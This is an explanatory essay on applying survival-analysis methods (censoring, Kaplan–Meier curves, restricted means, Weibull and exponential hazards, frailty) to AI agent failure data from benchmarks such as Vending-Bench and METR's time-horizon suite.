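If two clocks, such as steps and hours, always advance together, an operator cannot tell, even from a complete log, which one matters. Varying the number of steps per hour can separate them. Suppose one group of runs takes 20 steps per hour and fails at a rate of 0.03 per hour, while another takes 60 steps per hour and fails at 0.07 per hour. If both risks are constant and add together, the 40 extra steps account for the extra 0.04, so each step carries a risk of 0.001. The remaining 0.01 per hour depends only on elapsed time. This method works only if the pauses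 in the slower runs don't cause failures, such as dropped connections.

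## Runs that end without failing, and small samples

Many runs in an operator's log never failed because the trial ended, the budget ran out or a server went down while the agent was still working. These runs are right-censored, meaning that we know only a lower bound on their failure time. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, list three ways this happens with cancer patients: the study closes before the patient relapses, the researchers lose touch with the patient, or a different event makes further follow-up impossible. Close equivalents for an agent are a message limit, a lost log and a provider crash.

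Dropping unfinished runs or counting them as failures makes agents look worse than they are. Suppose 100 runs have a constant hazard of 0.02 per day, so they last 50 days on average, and the trial ends after 30 days. About 45 runs will have failed and 55 will still be going.

| What the analyst does with the 55 unfinished runs | Estimated mean time to failure |
|---|---|
| Drops them | 13.5 days |
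| Counts them as failing on day 30 | 22.6 days |
| Counts their 30 days of running time but no failure | 50 days |

The first two figures depend mostly on the length of the trial. A ten-day trial of the same agents would make both much lower.

### A survival curve from five runs

The last row of the table works only if the hazard is constant. The Kaplan–Meier method needs no such assumption. It includes an unfinished run for as long as someone was observing it and then removes it from the count. If n runs are under observation just before a failure time and d of them fail, the survival estimate changes by one factor:

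new S = old S × (1 − d/n)

Here are five invented runs, two of them censored.

| Day | What happens | Runs under observation just before | Factor | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Run A fails | 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 25 | Run B uses up its budget | 4 | none | 0.80 |
| 40 | Run C fails | 3 | 2/3 | 0.53 |
| 70 | Run D fails | 2 | 1/2 | 0.27 |
| 100 | The trial ends with run E still working | 1 | none | 0.27 |

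Run B's exit does not lower the curve, but it makes the later drops larger because fewer runs remain when each later failure occurs. The median is 70 days, the first age at which S is below one half. Either dropping runs B and E or counting them as failures would give a median of 40 days and no survivors at day 100.

With only five runs, the curve is very uncertain. Greenwood's formula, the usual one for Kaplan–Meier curves, gives a standard error of 0.23 at day 70. The simple 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.71, although a survival probability can't be negative. A version that stays between 0 and 1 gives about 0.01 to 0.69. Clark and colleagues note that confidence intervals are often wide at the tail of a curve and suggest ending the plot before the last follow-up date.

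### The restricted mean

Nobody can calculate the mean time to failure from these five runs, because run E had not failed. The restricted mean survival time avoids this by counting only the time up to a chosen horizon, t*. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define it as the mean of whichever is smaller, the failure time or t*, which equals the area under the survival curve up to t*:

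RMST(t*) = E[min(T, t*)] = ∫₀^t* S(t) dt

For the five runs and a horizon of 100 days, the area is 10 × 1 + 30 × 0.80 + 30 × 0.53 + 30 × 0.27, or 58 days, so a run works for an average of 58 of its first 100 days. With a horizon of 50 days the figure is about 39, so a restricted mean can't be interpreted without its horizon.

The restricted mean is also a good way to compare two agents whose survival curves cross. Royston and Parmar give the example of surgery that raises the risk of death at first but helps those who survive it. A scaffold that is fragile at start-up but runs steadily afterwards would show a similar pattern. No single hazard ratio describes such a case, whereas the difference in restricted means is the area between the two curves. Royston and Parmar warn that calculating the area directly from a Kaplan–Meier curve can be unreliable, and they prefer to fit a flexible smooth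 curve first.

### Vending-Bench's average days of sales

Vending-Bench, the vending-machine simulation, is a good test of how much published averages can support. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and reported the average number of days until it stopped selling. Some of their results:

| Operator | Days until sales stop | Share of the run | Fewest units sold in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
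| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 82.2% | 0 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 80.3% | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 73.2% | 65 |
| Human | 67 | 100.0% | 344 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 15.8% | 118 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 42.4% | 0 |

The one human tester was still selling when the session ended, so the human's 67 days is a censored value, not a failure time, and the share is 100%. The table is therefore not evidence that Sonnet outlasts a human.

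The models' averages may mix censored values and failure times in the same way, because the simulation stopped at 2,000 messages even if the agent was still selling. The percentages are also hard to interpret. Sonnet and o3-mini each had a run that sold nothing. If that run counts as 0%, the average over five runs cannot exceed 80%, but the reported percentages for both models do. Backlund and Petersson may have divided the average days of sales by the average run length, which would make Sonnet's runs average 124 days. Or they may have left out the runs without sales, in which case the percentages exclude the worst failures.

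On the first reading, Sonnet's four other runs kept making sales for about 85% of their combined length. All four might have stopped selling near the end, which would make five failures in five runs. Or three might have sold until the limit while the fourth stopped early, which would make two failures and three censored runs. The two cases would produce very different survival curves.

An average can also be far from the result of every run. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without a sale, so its 15-day average must come almost entirely from one run in which sales continued for about 75 days.

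The table supports the conclusion that some models, such as Gemini 2.0 Pro, usually stopped selling long before their runs ended. It cannot be used to estimate a median, a hazard rate or the shape of the hazard. To allow those estimates, a benchmark has to publish, for every run, the date of the last sale, the date the run ended and the reason it ended. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) finds that evaluations seldom record data in enough detail for survival methods.

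### Limits that stop runs already in trouble

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that a censored run was as likely to fail later as the runs that stayed under observation. Censoring is informative when this is false, as when an operator watches the logs and shuts down agents that look confused. If the true hazard is 0.02 per day and the operator stops half of the failing runs just before they fail, the measured hazard is 0.01 per day. Estimated survival at 30 days is then 74% instead of the correct 55%.

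A budget can also end a run that has not failed, even when no one is monitoring it. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, had coding agents repair short Python programs with and without a cap on tokens. In their main comparison, one open model attempted 136 tasks four times under each condition. It solved 73.5% of them with only a very high safety limit and 53.5% with an undisclosed cap.

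The cap stopped 253 of the 544 runs, and every run that it did not stop succeeded. Without the cap, about 144 runs failed. So roughly 57% of the stopped runs would have failed anyway, and the rest would have succeeded. Counting all of them as failures overstates the failure rate by 20 percentage points. Treating them as ordinary censored runs is worse, because with no failures left in the data, the agent would appear never to fail.

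Step limits are harder to judge. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs of coding agents were 13% to 83% longer than successful ones, which suggests that a limit mostly stops runs that are going badly. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found the same pattern for every agent it examined, but showed that much of it may come from hard tasks, which produce long runs whether or not the agent succeeds. Successful runs were longer than failed ones on 63% of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. Within a single task, a step limit may well be more likely to cut off a run that would have succeeded than one that would have failed.

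Agents also react differently to the same limit. In *RoboARC* (2026), a set of physical puzzles for robots, three agents used up their budget in 82–94% of their failed runs. Three others did so in 1–14% and usually gave up before reaching the limit, most often because time was running out. Treating budget stops as censored would remove most of the first group's failures but few of the second's, which could easily reverse their ranking.

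The most direct way to check whether stopped runs should count as failures is to rerun them with a looser limit or none. If most still fail, counting them as failures was about right. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and 5 million tokens to label millions of records cheaply, and also tried relaxing the budget.

When reruns are too expensive, an analyst can calculate the best and worst cases. In the five-run example, run B might have been about to fail when its budget ran out on day 25, or it might have lasted until day 100. Survival to day 100 is 20% in the first case and 40% in the second, compared with the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 27%. If those bounds are too far apart to be useful, the trial needs a larger budget.

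### Failures divided by exposure

If the hazard is constant, its estimate is the number of failures divided by the total exposure. The five runs had 3 failures in 10 + 25 + 40 + 70 + 100 = 245 days, which gives 0.012 per day, or one failure every 82 days. The 95% interval is 0.0025 to 0.036 per day, so the mean time to failure could be as short as 28 days or longer than a year.

When no runs fail, the estimated hazard is an implausible zero, but the data still give an upper bound. At a constant hazard λ, the chance of seeing no failures in a total exposure E is exp(−λE), which falls to 5% when λE = ln 20, or about 3. Any hazard above 3/E would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/E is the upper 95% bound. The 3 becomes 2.3 for a 90% bound and 4.6 for a 99% bound. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this kind of calculation for small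 medical trials with no adverse events.

Five runs of 100 days each, all without failure, give 500 days of exposure. If the hazard is constant, its 95% upper confidence bound is about 0.006 per day. Without that assumption, the analyst knows only that all five runs survived 100 days. If p is the true chance of surviving that long, the chance that all five survive is p⁵, which is 5% when p is about 0.55. The 95% lower confidence bound on 100-day survival is therefore about 55%.

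The two bounds agree at day 100, since exp(−0.006 × 100) is also 0.55. Assuming a constant hazard also gives a bound at every other age, such as at least 99.4% survival through day 1 and at least 30% through day 200. Without that assumption, five clean runs do not rule out a fault that stops every agent on day 101. And 500 clean one-day runs would give the same bound of 0.006 per day but no evidence about the second day.

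Both calculations also assume that the runs are independent. Five copies of one model with the same instructions and the same honest suppliers may all survive for the same reason, and all fail together when a supplier starts cheating.

### How many failures reveal the shape

The shape of the hazard takes far more data than its level. Suppose the failure times follow a Weibull curve, and the analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting that k differs from 1 in a test at the usual 5% level. By the standard large-sample approximation, the number of failures needed is about

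7.85 / (V × (ln k)²)

where V depends on how many runs fail before the cut-off. It is 1.64 if all of them do, 1.17 if half do and 1.03 if one in ten does.

| Share of runs that fail before the cut-off | Failures needed if k = 0.7 | Failures needed if k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38 | 29 |
| Half | 53 | 41 |
| One in ten | 60 | 47 |

A reliable agent therefore takes many runs to study. If only one run in ten fails, detecting k = 0.7 takes about 600 runs. Early cut-offs also make each failure less informative, because the observed failures cover a narrower range of ages.

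With five failures, the 95% interval for the shape parameter k extends from half the estimate to double it, so an estimate of 1 would be compatible with a hazard that falls steeply or one that rises steeply. No model in Vending-Bench had more than five runs in the main comparison, so even complete data on every run would be too little to show whether a model's hazard rises or falls. Pooling the models would provide enough failures but would mix agents with very different failure rates, which would distort the estimate of k.

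### Hazard regression on 84,540 runs

Short, cheap runs make large samples possible. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* includes 84,540 runs from eight models released in 2025 or earlier. The task copies the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one marshmallow right away or wait and get two. At each step, the agent either waits or claims the smaller reward, and claiming it counts as failure. Every run has the same 20-step limit regardless of how the agent is doing, so censoring at that limit is not informative.

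The experiment varied the character the agent had to play, whether it could see other agents' choices, and whether it had to question itself before deciding. To measure the effects, the researchers used a discrete-time hazard regression. This splits each run into one row per step, up to the claim or the cut-off, and fits a logistic regression to whether each row contains a claim:

ln(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = α_t + Xβ

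Here h(t) is the chance of a claim at step t among agents that have waited until then, and X describes the model and the experimental conditions. Each step has its own baseline α_t, so the hazard can take any shape over time. Exponentiating a coefficient in β gives an odds ratio, the factor by which a condition multiplies the odds of a claim at every step.

Averaged over eight models, playing a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of a claim by 8.65, and playing a senior multiplied them by 5.6. Compulsory self-questioning raised the odds by 10%, and seeing the other agents made no measurable difference. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports 19,200 runs of the same task on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone. For that model, playing a child multiplied the odds by 66, self-questioning raised them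 by 42%, and agents that could not see the others had 22% lower odds. An average over several models can evidently hide large effects in one of them.

Across all eight models, 6.2% of agents claimed the reward at the first opportunity and 17.6% did so at some point. The paper gives a median time to a claim of about 17 steps. This cannot be a Kaplan–Meier median, because more than 80% of agents never made a claim. It also cannot be the median among the agents that did, because the restricted mean of 16.47 steps implies that those agents lasted fewer than five steps on average, which would be impossible if half of them had lasted 17. The restricted mean and the high first-step rate both suggest that the risk was concentrated near the start.

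The Kaplan–Meier curves for individual models fall into three groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 had an early spike in the hazard. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early spike and a second rise after step 14. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had a low, nearly flat hazard. The pooled regression cannot reproduce these differences because it gives every model the same baseline shape and lets only the level vary. GPT-4o mini's flat shape is uncertain because the model had only 15 claims with a classified reason, fewer than the 47 to 60 failures in the table above for runs that rarely fail.

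## Constant and changing failure rates fitted to task-length data

The marshmallow runs lasted at most 20 steps. METR's time-horizon data cover tasks that take people from a second to about 30 hours, and Zhao counts 24,008 runs in the January 2026 release. The data record the final result of each run, but not when a failed run went wrong. Toby Ord and others have therefore plotted survival against task length, measured in human working time, instead of the age of the run. On these curves, S(t) is the share of tasks of length t that an agent completes.

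### Ord's constant-hazard model

In May 2025, Ord proposed that each agent fails at a constant rate for every minute that a person would need for the task. He pictured a task as a chain of subtasks that must all succeed. If each takes a person d minutes and the agent completes it with probability q, a task of t minutes contains t/d subtasks, and the q^n rule for independent subtasks gives

S(t) = q^(t/d) = exp(−λt), where λ = −ln(q)/d

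This is the exponential curve, with a hazard of λ per human minute. The subtasks can differ in length, because the model requires only that the chance of success depend on total length. One 60-minute task is then as risky as six 10-minute tasks, or as a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks.

The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, measured in human working time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks would complete 81% of two-hour tasks and 66% of four-hour tasks.

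The exponential curve is also memoryless, which means that S(t + u)/S(t) = S(u). If an agent with a half-life of one hour has completed five hours of an eight-hour task, its chance of finishing is one in eight, the same as for a fresh three-hour task. Ord noted that this would be surprising in an agent that reasons. One might expect the agent to benefit from what it learned in the first five hours, or to suffer from small mistakes it made. He also took the model's good fit as a sign that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from errors.

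### The predicted 80% horizon

The model makes a prediction that needs no fitting. Let T_p be the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p. Setting exp(−λT_p) = p gives T_p = −ln(p)/λ. Dividing the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon cancels λ:

T_80 / T_50 = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

Every agent's 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of its 50% horizon. An agent with an 80% chance of getting through each of three successive periods has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of getting through all three.

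A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across all the models in the original paper, however, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons that were roughly one fifth of the 50% horizons.

A Weibull curve can accommodate a ratio of one fifth. On that curve, the ratio becomes

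T_p / T_50 = (ln(p) / ln(0.5))^(1/k)

so k = ln(0.322)/ln(0.2), or about 0.70. METR's own figures thus hinted from the start at a hazard that falls with task length. They were weak evidence, because the 80% horizons are not independent measurements.

### How well the exponential curve fitted

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents. His curves fit the data better than METR's for some agents, worse for others, and about equally well overall. He preferred the exponential because it has one parameter instead of two and is the simplest survival curve. He did not run a formal statistical comparison but called for one.

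His claim required only that the failure rate be roughly constant, and he did not know whether the pattern would hold on other sets of tasks. METR's tasks were all scored automatically, involved no other agents and put few limits on resources. In a footnote he added that a mixture of easier and harder tasks could make the overall hazard seem to fall even if it was constant for each task.

The curve for METR's human testers did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard, this would fall to 25% at three hours, 12.5% at six and about 6% at twelve, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time at twelve hours. Ord suggested people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also pointed out that the curve combined people of different ability, which could produce the same slow decline.

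The exponential curve later fitted a different kind of task fairly well. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) used 50 problems from Project Euler, a website where people solve mathematical puzzles by writing programs. They defined each problem's length as the geometric mean of its five fastest human solving times. For each AI system, they sorted the problems into six groups by length and fitted an exponential curve that started at 100% success. The median R² over 22 systems was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit. The curve for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting had an R² of 0.994 and a half-life of about four hours.

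Each curve has only six points, and the half-life for GPT-5.4 ranged from 3.8 to 5 hours depending on the number of groups. Holmes and Schmitt also left out any group in which a system solved nothing, which removes some of the evidence most likely to contradict a slow decline. In a separate test of the starting point, they let the curve begin at any value, and it began between 85% and 115% for 18 of the 22 systems.

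GPT-5.1 had the poorest fit, with an R² of 0.47. On a logistic curve like METR's, its 80% horizon was 21 minutes and its 50% horizon was 41 minutes. The ratio between them, about one half, is larger than a constant hazard predicts, and a Weibull curve would need a k of about 1.7 to produce it. The hazard for this model therefore seems to rise with problem length, the opposite of what METR's data suggest. Holmes and Schmitt warn that Project Euler is not an ideal test of the chain-of-subtasks model, because many of its problems depend on finding a single mathematical insight.

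### Hamilton's Weibull fits and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton formally compared a Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic curve by fitting both to METR's data for each leading model and for the human testers. Hamilton repeatedly resampled the data to get an uncertainty range for each k and, as a check, also fitted a Bayesian model that estimated the parameters of all the agents together. A rerun in February, after METR enlarged its task suite, gave much the same results.

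The estimated k was below 1 for every model and for people. It was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Since the hazard on a Weibull curve is proportional to t^(k−1), the hazard at ten hours is 40% of the hazard at one hour when k is 0.6, and 23% when k is 0.37. A Weibull curve with the human k and a median of an hour and a half gives 22% success at twelve hours, which reproduces the human result that had puzzled Ord.

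Hamilton found no link between k and model size. Larger and more capable models had a lower hazard at all task lengths because their scale parameter improved, but the shape of the curve did not change systematically. In the February update, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had scale parameters similar to the human one, but their k was still higher than the human k. Hamilton cautioned that the two parameters are correlated and that the data are limited, especially for weak models that fail almost every task.

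These results changed Ord's mind, and on 4 February 2026 he wrote that agents probably do not have a constant hazard or a half-life. He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the Weibull's extra parameter guarantees a fit at least as good. All the models attempted the same tasks, which makes the evidence less decisive, because an unusual selection of tasks could lower k for all of them at once. Kwa and colleagues had already warned that errors in the horizons are highly correlated between models.

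Ord describes the models' values of k as clustered around 0.6, the bottom of the range for leading models. The 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon if k is 0.6, and 28% if k is 0.9. METR's ratio of one fifth lies between these two figures.

For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower success rate on shorter ones. For example, if a person with a k of 0.37 and an agent with a k of 0.6 both have a 50% horizon of five hours, the person succeeds on 31% of 20-hour tasks and the agent on 20%. On 15-minute tasks, the person succeeds 80% of the time and the agent 89%.

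Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5's k to be close to the human value because the model had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. Hamilton's estimate was instead similar to those for other models, and Ord suspected noise. The Weibull formula suggests that the gap between the two horizons was too narrow to require a human-like k. For a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a k of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, and a k of 0.37 gives about 13 minutes. In an online discussion that month, METR's Thomas Kwa put the 80% horizon at 42 minutes for what he believed was this model.

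The stability of k also fits METR's original data, in which the 80% and 50% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 and 212 days. This happens when the whole curve stretches to the right without changing shape. Horizons that double every seven months imply a hazard that halves every seven months only if the hazard is constant, though Ord applied this inference to non-constant hazards too in the web version of the 2025 essay. On a Weibull curve with a k of 0.7, halving the hazard at every length multiplies all the horizons by 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7. To double the horizons, the hazard needs to fall by only 38%.

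### How the curves differ at 99%

Hamilton could not tell from the data whether the Weibull or the log-logistic curve was correct. By a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, the Weibull was better for seven models and the log-logistic for seven others. The log-logistic did slightly better in the Bayesian model. Ord leaned slightly towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible a priori.

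The choice makes little difference near the 50% horizon, but the 99% horizon is, by Ord's account, twenty times shorter on the Weibull curve. The formulas for the two horizons are

Weibull: T_99 = T_50 × (ln(0.99)/ln(0.5))^(1/k) = T_50 × 0.0145^(1/k)

Log-logistic: T_99 = T_50 × (1/99)^(1/β)

The table applies them to an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours. It also gives the task length at which the agent succeeds 10% of the time.

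| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 10% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 97 minutes | 4 minutes 21 seconds | 17 hours |
| Weibull, k = 0.7 | 59 minutes | 43 seconds | 28 hours |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.86 | 60 minutes | 86 seconds | 64 hours |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 45 minutes | 16 seconds | 37 hours |
| Log-logistic, β = 1.13 | 88 minutes | 5 minutes 8 seconds | 35 hours |

The second and third rows match METR's ratio of one fifth, and their 99% horizons differ by a factor of two. The last two rows differ by a factor of twenty at 99%, but they also differ by a factor of two at 80%. Ord's twentyfold gap therefore depends on the fitted values of k and β, not only on the choice of formula. If both curves have the same 50% and 80% horizons and k is between 0.6 and 0.9, the gap at 99% is about twofold.

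Even the most favourable curve in the table gives a 99% horizon of only about five minutes for an agent that completes half of all five-hour tasks. Moving from a constant hazard (the half-life model) to a k of 0.7 cuts the 99% horizon to about a sixth and raises the 10% horizon from 17 hours to 28. The half-life model would therefore have overestimated success on short tasks and underestimated it on long ones.

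The choice of curve also affects forecasts of when the 99% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon. The 50% horizon has to double about six times before then on the exponential curve, and almost nine times with a k of 0.7. At the original METR paper's seven-month doubling time, this would take 3.6 and 5.1 years respectively. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, which better matches recent progress, it would take 2.2 and 3.1 years.

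METR's data include too few short tasks to show which curve fits better. For one-minute tasks, the Weibull curve with k = 0.7 predicts a 1.3% failure rate, and the log-logistic curve with β = 0.86 predicts 0.7%. Distinguishing these rates with 80% power would take about 2,400 independent tasks, but METR's whole suite has 228.

The kind of task also changes at about one minute. The shorter tasks in METR's suite are single questions that models answer without working through a problem in steps, while the longer ones require an agent to use tools. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at this boundary. When one curve is fitted to both groups, the difference between them appears as an effect of length. Most of the 99% horizons in the table fall near this boundary.

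### Barry's tests of METR's modelling choices

In a March 2026 note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the statistician Alexander Barry examined how much the horizons depend on the analysis. METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting code, a penalty on steep curves that made every curve somewhat too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had also generally reduced the 80% horizons, so it explains at least part of the gap between the ratio of 80% to 50% horizons that METR found, one fifth, and the 0.322 that Ord predicted.

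Barry then tried about ten alternatives to METR's curve, including a Weibull, a logistic curve capped at 99.5% success, and several methods that let the data determine the shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most results stayed within METR's published confidence intervals, which are very wide.

A few failures on easy tasks strongly affect the fitted logistic curve, because it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks and the fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. If an agent completes 90% of some tasks where the curve predicted 99.9%, the curve becomes shallower. Barry demonstrated this by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to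 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

A small fixed risk per task, such as the chance of misreading the instructions, also affects the estimate of k. It makes up a larger share of the total risk on shorter tasks, and a Weibull curve can fit that pattern only with a lower k. The estimate may therefore fall below 1 even if the rest of the risk grows in proportion to task length.

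To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and the Weibull and most other logistic versions did almost as well. Fitting a separate slope for each model made predictions slightly worse, so the apparent differences in shape between models are probably mostly noise. This makes Hamilton's failure to find a link between k and model size less informative, because a weak link would be hard to detect with such noisy estimates.

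In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that the shared slope was better on all but one of twelve measures of predictive accuracy. Their own flexible curves did better still on all twelve. The improvement came mostly from models with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where difficulty hardly increases with task length. This flat range extends to 30 minutes. If success barely changes over that range, the hazard is close to zero there and must rise again at longer lengths. A Weibull curve cannot follow that pattern for any k. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincided over the task lengths METR had tested.

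Errors in the human times are another reason to doubt a low k. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. Such errors mix easier tasks with harder ones at each recorded length, which flattens the curve. Barry added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error.

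For Opus 4.6 with a Weibull curve, this correction lowered the 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 14 minutes. The formula for the ratio of horizons gives a k of about 0.5 before the correction and about 0.66 after it, so mistimed tasks could account for a substantial part of the apparent fall in the hazard. The correction is very uncertain, however. When Barry added as much error as the data probably already contain, the 50% horizon sometimes did not change and sometimes more than doubled.

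The uncorrected fits to Opus 4.6 can also be used to check the twentyfold gap. Barry's percentages imply a 50% horizon of about 11 hours on the Weibull curve and 12 hours on the log-logistic, and an 80% horizon of about 68 minutes and 70 minutes respectively. Extended to 99%, the Weibull curve gives roughly 8 seconds and the log-logistic 19 seconds, a difference of two and a half times. Neither 99% figure is a useful guide to how long a task anyone could safely give the model.

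Barry considered task selection more important than any of these choices. Leaving out the tasks with public solutions reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that change came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model does unusually well.

Researchers also disagree about the 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) uses a model in which tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. The second figure is lower because hard tasks reduce the success rate by more than easy ones raise it. Moss concludes that METR's published 80% horizons are about ten times too long.

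Kwa and Barry replied that METR's curve uses the results on all tasks of each length and so already reflects the hard ones. Moss accepted that METR's figure did not describe tasks of average difficulty, but doubted that it captured the full spread of difficulty. Barry's Bayesian analysis gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. Barry suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the expert guesses for real variation in difficulty.

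### Task length is not run age

All these curves describe success on tasks of different lengths, not how the risk changes as an agent works through one task. The data therefore do not support the title of Ord's revised essay, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

Getting from one to the other requires the prefix assumption, which is that the early part of a long task is as hard as the same steps are when they form the whole task. This could easily be false. The first hour of a ten-hour programming task may be riskier than a one-hour task because there is much more code to read, or safer because it is spent on easy setup. METR's tasks of different lengths are different tasks, so which is more common cannot be determined from the success rates.

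A low k may also reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks. According to Zhao, under a standard model of such a mix, the k from a Weibull fit is only a lower bound on the k within each task. A fitted k of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during a task.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours and a fitted k of 0.6. It completes 50% of five-hour tasks and 35% of ten-hour tasks. If it is halfway through a ten-hour task, its chance of finishing depends on the share of agents that get through the first five hours of such a task, which may differ from the 50% that complete five-hour tasks. An operator can divide 35% by 50% to get a 70% chance only if that share is also 50%. If it is 60%, the chance is 58%, and the second half is riskier than the first. If it is 40%, the chance is 88%.

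## How differences between tasks and runs distort the hazard curve

A hazard curve pooled over many tasks can fall even though no task becomes safer as the agent works on it. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of 1 per hour on half of its tasks and 0.01 per hour on the other half, and the operator can't tell which are which. If the agent starts one run on each of many such tasks, the pooled figures look like this.

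| Hours | Runs surviving | Share of survivors on hard tasks | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.505 |
| 1 | 68% | 27% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 56% | 12% | 0.130 |
| 3 | 51% | 5% | 0.058 |
| 5 | 48% | 0.7% | 0.017 |

The pooled hazard falls thirtyfold in five hours, although the failure rate on each task never changes. Runs on hard tasks fail early, which leaves mostly runs on easy ones. If h₁ and h₂ are the hazards of the two groups and π(t) is the share of survivors who belong to group 1, then

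h(t) = π(t)h₁(t) + (1 − π(t))h₂(t)

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, apply this formula to released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. The decline could mean that each prisoner is gradually reforming, but it would also appear if some had reformed before release, the rest never would, and the risk within each group stayed constant.

Pooling can also hide a rising hazard. In another of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, 5% of a population is immune and the risk for everyone else rises steadily with age. The pooled hazard peaks at about age 43 and falls below 0.01 by age 75, when the hazard for those who are not immune has reached 0.15. Tasks on which an agent never fails would affect its pooled hazard in the same way.

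The pooled hazard is still the right one for some forecasts. An operator who knows only that a run has lasted five hours should expect a failure rate of about 0.017 per hour. But it would be a mistake to conclude that agents become more reliable as they run, or to combine short jobs into long ones for that reason. An agent five hours into a hard task still fails at a rate of 1 per hour.

### Frailty of the task and frailty of the run

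Statisticians call an unobserved difference of this kind frailty. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, found that standard methods, which ignore it, underestimate how fast individual people age. In the usual model, a frailty Z multiplies a hazard that otherwise has the same shape for everyone. If H₀(t) is the shared cumulative hazard, the pooled survival curve is the average over all values of Z:

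S(t) = E[exp(−Z × H₀(t))]

For agents, frailty can come from the task or the run. A task may be hard because the code is obscure or a tool is missing, and every run of that task faces the same difficulty. A single run may also be more likely to fail because the agent misdiagnosed a bug early on, while another run of the same task gets the diagnosis right.

Both kinds of frailty can produce the same pooled curve, but they lead to different results when a task is repeated. In the example above, 48% of runs last five hours. Two runs of the same task both last that long 45% of the time if the hazard depends on the task, but only 23% of the time if each run draws one of the two hazards at random.

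The intraclass correlation measures this difference. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. For success at five hours, it is 0.89 if the hazard depends on the task and 0 if it depends on the run. The higher the correlation, the less information repeated runs of the same task provide about an agent's average success rate. At 0.89, six runs of one task provide about as much information as 1.1 runs of different tasks.

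### Evidence from repeated runs

Frailty varies widely between tasks in coding benchmarks. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent eight times on each of 150 programming tasks. The agent solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none, with an overall success rate of 68%. If every task had a 68% chance of success, the agent would have solved only about seven tasks in all eight runs, and it would almost certainly have solved every task at least once.

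Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in METR's data. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result. If the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length, this would happen in about 60% of cases.

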